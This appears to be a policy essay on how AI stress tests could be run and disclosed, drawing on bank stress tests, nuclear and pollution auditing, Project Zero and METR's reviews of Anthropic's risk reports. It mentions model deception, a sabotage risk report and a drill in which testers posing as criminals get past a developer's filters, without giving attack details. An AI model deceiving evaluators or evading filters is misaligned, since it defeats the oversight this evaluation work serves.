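Licensed private auditors could hire specialists faster and pay them more than a government body could. A Californian bill introduced in 2025, SB 813, proposed that the state approve private bodies to certify AI models, with some protection in lawsuits for developers that earned a certificate. Private auditors could repeat the rating agencies' failures, but changing how they are hired and paid can fix part of that problem. In a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned factories' pollution auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had some of their readings checked. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely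 that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories cut their pollution. The checks would work less well for AI, because deception by a model is harder to measure than smoke, but auditors could still be assigned at random and paid from a common fund. A shortage of auditors is harder to fix, and the state will hesitate to take away a licence if only four groups can do the work.

An industry body under state oversight has the best access to expertise. After the Three Mile Island accident, American nuclear companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends experienced engineers from other plants to inspect each member. Its grades are confidential, but they affect insurance costs, and chief executives dislike doing badly in front of their peers. The companies had a strong reason to police one another, since another accident at any plant could have ended the industry. AI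 developers may share that interest, but they compete far more directly than power companies did, and the largest could write rules that keep smaller rivals out.

Peer pressure also has limits. The institute criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting its managers to change. In March 1987 the government regulator shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. The institute's criticism helped to force out the company's leaders only after the shutdown.

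The most promising arrangement for frontier developers is therefore a state supervisor that shares the testing with outside evaluators. It would set the scenarios and pass marks, assign the evaluators, pay them from the levy and order repairs. This would give METR or a commercial auditor a legal right to the access they now have to negotiate, and would stop developers from choosing the friendliest reviewer. Sector regulators would keep responsibility for hospitals and banks, and an industry body could share near misses among developers.

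The supervisor should also test the evaluators by having developers plant weaknesses for them to find. An evaluator that repeatedly missed them would get no more assignments.

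## What to publish, and what to keep secret

A supervisor with legal powers over developers would learn things that few outsiders should read, such as the trick that got a criminal group past a company's filters. It would also have to persuade hospitals, investors and voters to believe its tests, which is hard if it publishes nothing. It has four things to disclose or withhold:

| | Why publish it | Why keep it secret |
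|---|---|---|
| The scenario, before the test | The tested party can prepare, and outsiders can object that it is too mild | The party may prepare for that event and no other |
| The method | Outsiders can find mistakes in it | The party can exploit the mistakes instead of reporting them |
| The results for each organisation | Customers and investors can act on them | A bad result can start a run or guide an attacker |
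| The repairs | Missing a public deadline is embarrassing | Until the repair is finished, attackers know where to look |

Advance notice of a scenario does most harm when a party can prepare cheaply just for the day of the test, as a hospital can by hiring extra radiologists. If the hospital knows only that its AI agent will go offline on some Monday in winter, it has to keep a fourth radiologist on call all winter, which is what the regulator wants. The regulator should therefore announce the event but not the date.

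Publishing a method makes its faults much easier to find, but does not guarantee that anyone will correct them. OFHEO published its model of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in full. The model still went out of date, but researchers could later reconstruct the test and show what was wrong with it.

Bank regulators already publish some of the fixes they require. In September 2026 they released feedback letters to 15 banking groups on their plans for being wound up in a crisis (the Federal Reserve's *Agencies publish resolution plan feedback letters for 15 banking organizations*, 2026). Similar letters in June 2024 named weaknesses in the plans of four of the largest American banks and told them to fix these in their next plans, due a year later. Such letters are fairly safe to publish because the flaws in a plan for closing a bank are of little use to a thief. Publishing the flaws in a plan for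 protecting model weights could help someone steal them.

### When hiding a bad result can help

In *Stress Tests and Information Disclosure* (2018), the economists Itay Goldstein and Yaron Leitner asked when a regulator should reveal what it knows about individual banks. In their model, a bank needs a certain amount of cash and can raise it by selling an asset. Investors cannot tell good assets from bad ones, but the regulator can.

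Suppose each of ten banks needs 100 to survive. A strong bank's asset is worth 120 on average and a weak bank's is worth 60. When investors can't tell assets apart, they pay the average value for each.

| What the regulator does | Good times: 7 strong banks, 3 weak | Bad times: 5 strong banks, 5 weak |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes nothing | Price 102, all 10 survive | Price 90, none survive |
| Publishes every result | 7 survive | 5 survive |
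| Passes the strong banks and two weak ones | 9 survive | Price 103, 7 survive |

In good times, the regulator can save every bank by publishing nothing. Doing so in bad times would ruin them all, so it has to reveal something, but it saves more banks by passing two weak ones than by disclosing everything. A strong bank will sell its asset for less than the asset's average value because the asset might pay out less than the bank needs. Investors know that two of the seven banks that passed are weak, so they are not deceived. But the regulator must keep to its rule, because if it passed a third weak bank, the price would fall to 97.5 and none of the eight would be saved.

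This argument gives little support to lenient grades for AI developers. Mixing strong banks with weak ones works because the strong banks' assets raise the price the weak ones receive. A hospital whose supplier has poor safeguards gets no protection from another developer's good ones. The theory is more relevant when the reaction to the news would cause the harm, for example if 200 hospitals switched off the same agent on the same morning. Even then, it supports only a short delay while the regulator arranges extra radiologists, and the hospitals should hear before the public.

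### When a secret model is too frightening

The usual argument for keeping a regulator's stress-test model secret is that banks will exploit a model they can read. *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (Leitner and Williams, 2023) shows that secrecy can also deter banks from making useful loans, because they fear failing the test for reasons they cannot foresee.

In an invented example, a bank can choose among ten kinds of loan, eight sound and two bad, and it knows which are which. The regulator's model wrongly rejects one sound kind and accepts one bad kind. The bank earns 10 from each sound kind that the model accepts. It earns 6 from the accepted bad kind, because others bear most of the losses. If the model rejects a kind, the bank earns nothing from it and pays a penalty.

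| Penalty for a rejected kind | Loans made if the model is secret | Loans made if the model is public |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 sound kinds, 1 bad | 7 sound kinds, 1 bad |
| 30 | 7 sound kinds | 7 sound kinds, 1 bad |
| 100 | None | 7 sound kinds, 1 bad |

Secrecy works well with the middle penalty. The bank avoids bad kinds of loan, which have an even chance of rejection, but still makes sound ones, which have only a one in eight chance. With the small penalty, the bank takes the risk of making bad loans anyway, and with the large one it stops lending altogether. A regulator that punishes failure severely therefore has more reason to explain how it tests. The same is true of a supervisor that can take an AI developer's product off the market.

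### Europe's passes in 2010 and 2011

European regulators published results for each bank in 2010, but outsiders had good reason to doubt the method. The test counted losses on government bonds only if a bank held them for trading, and banks meant to keep most of these bonds until they matured. Investors were worried about those bonds because Greece had needed a rescue that spring. Regulators asked the banks to publish their holdings, but six of the 14 German banks at first did not. Ireland's two largest banks passed this test shortly before the country's rescue.

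The new European Banking Authority repeated the exercise in July 2011 with 90 banks. Eight failed, with a combined shortfall of €2.5 billion. Dexia, a Franco-Belgian bank, passed easily with a projected capital ratio of about 10%, but governments had to rescue it that October. It had relied heavily on short-term borrowing, a risk that the capital test did not properly cover. Spain's Bankia also passed but needed a rescue the following year.

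The data published with the 2011 test were nevertheless more useful than its grades. The authority released over 3,000 figures for each bank, including its holdings of each country's bonds, so analysts who thought the scenario too mild could apply their own losses. Giovanni Petrella and Andrea Resti studied how share prices reacted and found that the results gave investors new information. In December the authority valued government bonds at market prices and raised the required capital ratio from 5% to 9%, which produced a shortfall of about €115 billion.

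By 2014 the authority was publishing up to 12,000 figures per bank. The results were more believable, but the ECB had also inspected the banks' loans beforehand, so publishing more was not the only reason.

Detailed results can also be dangerous. In July 2016 the test projected that Italy's Monte dei Paschi would end a recession with a capital ratio below zero. Over the following months, customers withdrew billions of euros, the bank failed to raise €5 billion from investors, and the Italian state had to step in. The bank's bad loans were already widely known, so the test was not the only cause. But when the authority published the result, Italy had no public fund ready to supply the missing capital, whereas the US Treasury had one in 2009.

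### The American dispute over secret models

The Federal Reserve published its scenarios and each bank's results, but described its models only in part. On 23 December 2024 it promised to seek public comment on the models, and bank trade groups sued the next day. According to Bloomberg Government's *Banks Sue Fed in Challenge to How Stress Tests Are Conducted* (2024), the groups wanted the public to have a say in the tests' design and did not ask the court to abolish them. Banking Dive quotes their complaint that the Fed had "adopted in secret" models that caused unexplained swings in capital requirements. The groups argued that banks had to hold extra capital in case requirements rose unexpectedly, which left less to lend to small businesses.

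Their legal argument was about due process. The test result sets a binding requirement, and American agencies must normally publish a proposed rule and consider comments before imposing such a requirement. The Bank Policy Institute, one of the groups that sued, had made the case in July 2024 in a reply to Daniel Tarullo, who guided the Fed's tests until 2017. It compared the secret models to a speed limit set by a hidden formula, under which everyone drives slowly and still gets fined. It also pointed out that other capital rules are public, even though banks can arrange their business around those too.

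The institute also argued that secrecy lets mistakes go unchallenged. The Fed's models usually project larger losses than the banks' own, and the institute took this as evidence that the Fed's models were poor. That evidence is weak, since banks benefit from low estimates. A better example is the 2023 scenario, which assumed that high inflation would soon pass. The institute thinks outsiders might have challenged that assumption. Assumptions of this kind made the Fed's tests a poor guide to Silicon Valley Bank's risks.

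Michael Barr voted against the proposals to publish the models in October 2025. He had compared full disclosure to handing out exam questions in advance. In his *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (2025), he gave several further reasons:

- Banks will object where a model is too harsh and keep quiet where it is too lenient, so each round of comments may weaken the test.
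- If every bank can see which assets the model treats too kindly, they may all buy those assets and lose money together.
- Banks may spend less on their own risk models and copy the Fed's, a "model monoculture" in which everyone overlooks the same danger.
- The Fed can stop publishing next year's models, but it cannot take back what banks have already read.

Barr also objected to the Fed's proposed changes to the models themselves. Three of the new models would have raised projected capital ratios in the 2024 or 2025 test by about one percentage point, or roughly $115 billion. The Fed expected a new model of banks' income to offset most of this increase. Barr doubted that the offset would last, because the income model relied on estimates from the banking industry.

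Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, supported the proposals. She said the tests had always had "limited transparency" and no meaningful way to appeal, according to ABA Banking Journal (2025).

The first round of comments offers some support for Barr's worry that the tests would gradually weaken. A Federal Reserve staff memo shows that some shocks to securities and commodities were milder in the final 2026 scenarios than in the proposed ones, though the Fed called the two versions "substantially similar". In *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension* (2026), Barr also treated the decision to freeze banks' buffers until 2027 as proof that public comment was already making the tests stagnate.

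The banks got most of what they wanted. The final rules of September 2026 include the yearly comments and the averaging of results. They also subject banks with large trading businesses to two market shocks, and only the larger loss will count. The Fed expects the changes to halve the yearly swings in capital requirements without materially changing their overall level, as Bao Yilong reported for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. Barr cast the only vote against the rules. Christopher Appel, a former Fed official now at the advocacy group Better Markets, called the tests an increasingly hollow exercise. In early December the trade groups decided to withdraw their lawsuit, according to the Chinese financial site CFi.CN.

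It is too early to know who was right. Campbell (2026) reported in *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* that the banks' combined capital ratio fell less in the June 2026 test than in any since 2020. The scenario and higher interest income could explain the smaller fall without any gaming.

### Publish the rule and hide the question

Barr and the banks were partly arguing about different things. Banks need to know the rules they must follow, but they should not know the test questions in advance. The Fed could not easily publish the rules without revealing the test, because the models it uses in the test also calculate how much capital each bank must hold.

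In a drill for an AI developer, the supervisor can publish the rule that the developer must stop a criminal group before it obtains 500 harmful answers, while keeping the date and the attack secret. The developer then knows exactly what it must achieve and can appeal if the testers miscount. Because the attack is secret, the developer cannot pass by teaching its filters to recognise that one attack.

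The supervisor would still need to consult the public on its pass marks and types of scenario, but not before every drill. To make time for comments, Fed staff proposed starting each test from banks' accounts at the end of September instead of December. Three months matter little for most loans, but an AI developer may replace its model in that time. A consultation every two years would be enough for these rules, with a faster procedure for new dangers.

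Barr's worry about one-sided comments also applies to AI stress tests, since developers will have the most staff and the strongest motive to comment. The supervisor could pay an independent group to argue that the test is too easy, and publish its replies to both the group and the companies.

### What Anthropic let METR see

The clearest example of this problem in AI so far is METR's assessment of how fast research is moving at Anthropic. METR saw far more than the public did. The assessment was not a stress test, because it had no scenario or pass mark.

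METR and Anthropic had already disagreed about the automation of AI research. In May 2026 METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on this subject, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on an internal survey about the use of its models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because of its sample size and wording, and because people find it hard to judge how much AI speeds up their work. It also thought the argument did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

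METR had access to internal data for the next assessment. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. In a separate review, METR also said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

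If this pace continues, a developer that expected six months to prepare safeguards for the next level of ability may have only three. Outsiders therefore have good reason to check the estimate, but they cannot do so properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Anthropic's reason was that the evidence could speed up other developers. This is plausible, since details of which research tasks AI now does well would show rivals where to use it, which could accelerate the race that worries METR's readers. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial advantage, and outsiders cannot tell how much each motive counted.

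The case for publishing the evidence is that readers who cannot see it have to trust both the reviewer's judgement and the company's choice of what to hide. METR says its purpose is to inform the public about the risks and abilities of advanced AI. A finding of "about twice as fast" does this, but another expert cannot tell from the redacted version whether 1.5 or three times would have been a better estimate.

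Even so, publishing the assessment was much better than publishing nothing, because it made public a number that was less comfortable for Anthropic than the company's own August report. On 10 November Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress, "based on what we expect from future models" rather than on what it had observed from current ones. Investors could compare that statement with METR's assessment, though the timing does not prove that METR's work prompted it.

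Anthropic's reason for secrecy applies only to people who might build a competing model, so AISI or the EU AI Office could read the same evidence and publish one sentence saying whether they agreed with METR's estimate. Readers would then no longer depend on one reviewer, though this would not replace publishing the evidence.

A reviewer should list both the redactions in a report and the evidence left out of it, because readers can see that a passage was redacted but not that evidence was never included. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR received both the redacted and the unredacted drafts, and its March 2026 review of a later report covered what Anthropic had removed from the public version. The February report on automated research was harder to judge. Anthropic did not ask METR to comment on any specific redactions, but the report summarised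 internal tests, monitoring and the survey without including the underlying evidence, and METR did not review whether leaving it out was appropriate.

### Who can see a dangerous finding

A finding that is too dangerous to publish can usually still be shared safely with some people. The supervisor should ask who could misuse it, and share it with anyone else who needs it.

| Finding | Who could misuse it | Who should still see it |
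|---|---|---|
| A trick that gets past a developer's filters | Criminals | The regulator, and other developers whose filters may have the same flaw |
| The hours a company needs to notice a theft | Thieves and hostile states | The regulator and a few cleared reviewers |
| How AI speeds up a company's research | Rival developers | The regulator and government testers |
| A fault in an agent that hospitals use | Few people, but news of it may cause a rush to switch off | The hospitals first, then the public once help is ready |

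Giving all these findings the same "confidential" label would be a mistake, because other developers appear in the first row but must not see the evidence in the third.

Other industries already share sensitive results this way. In CBEST, a British programme, testers attack financial firms' live systems. Regulators see each firm's weaknesses, and the Bank of England publishes the common ones without naming firms. This helps firms with the same weaknesses, but customers cannot tell which banks to avoid.

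Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in widely used software, has a disclosure policy closer to what AI stress tests should use. It normally gives a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. Since July 2025 it has also announced, within about a week of reporting a flaw, which product is affected and when the deadline expires. This lets the public hold the company to the deadline without learning how to exploit the flaw.

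Each secret also needs an expiry date, because a company usually has no good reason to hide a flaw once it has repaired it, but may still want to avoid embarrassment. After hearing from the developer, the supervisor should decide what stays secret and set a date to reconsider each item.

### A disclosure template

The misuse example shows what each audience would receive. The developer's access checks and filters fail together, and its staff take two hours to detect and block the criminals, who obtain 2,000 harmful answers against a pass mark of 500. The dates are invented. The public column shows what the supervisor would publish a week after the test.

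| | The public | The regulator | Other developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the scenario | The supervisor. An outside evaluator chose the date. The developer asked for a warning and did not get one | All correspondence about the choice | Same as the public |
| Scenario | Access checks and filters fail together (announced a month before) | The exact attack | The attack, within three days, if their filters may share the flaw |
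| Method and pass mark | Testers pose as criminals. They may obtain at most 500 harmful answers | Logs, test accounts and assumptions | Enough detail to repeat the drill |
| What was left out | Copies of the model on partners' computers, and instructions for biological weapons | The reasons, and the dates when testers will cover them | Same as the public |
| What failed | The company blocked the group too late | One hour to detect, one hour to block, 2,000 harmful answers | Which kind of filter failed, and why |
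| Repair | A cap on new accounts since 3 March. An automatic brake by 2 April, with a named executive responsible. A new test in April | The design of the brake and weekly progress | The design of the brake, once it works |
| What is secret | Two items, the attack and the response times, because they would help criminals. The supervisor will review this on 2 May | Nothing | The response times |

The cap on new accounts comes before the announcement, so by the time criminals read about the weakness, it is already harder to exploit. If the brake works in the April test, the supervisor can publish the figures for both tests, 2,000 harmful answers before the repair and 200 after. Hospitals and other customers could then compare developers by how often they fail and how quickly they repair their failures.

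If the developer misses the April deadline, the public entry changes to "overdue" and it must not accept new customers until the developer passes the test. The supervisor should not then copy Project Zero and publish the attack. Users of faulty software can sometimes protect themselves once they know the details, but the victims of a misused AI model may never have used it.
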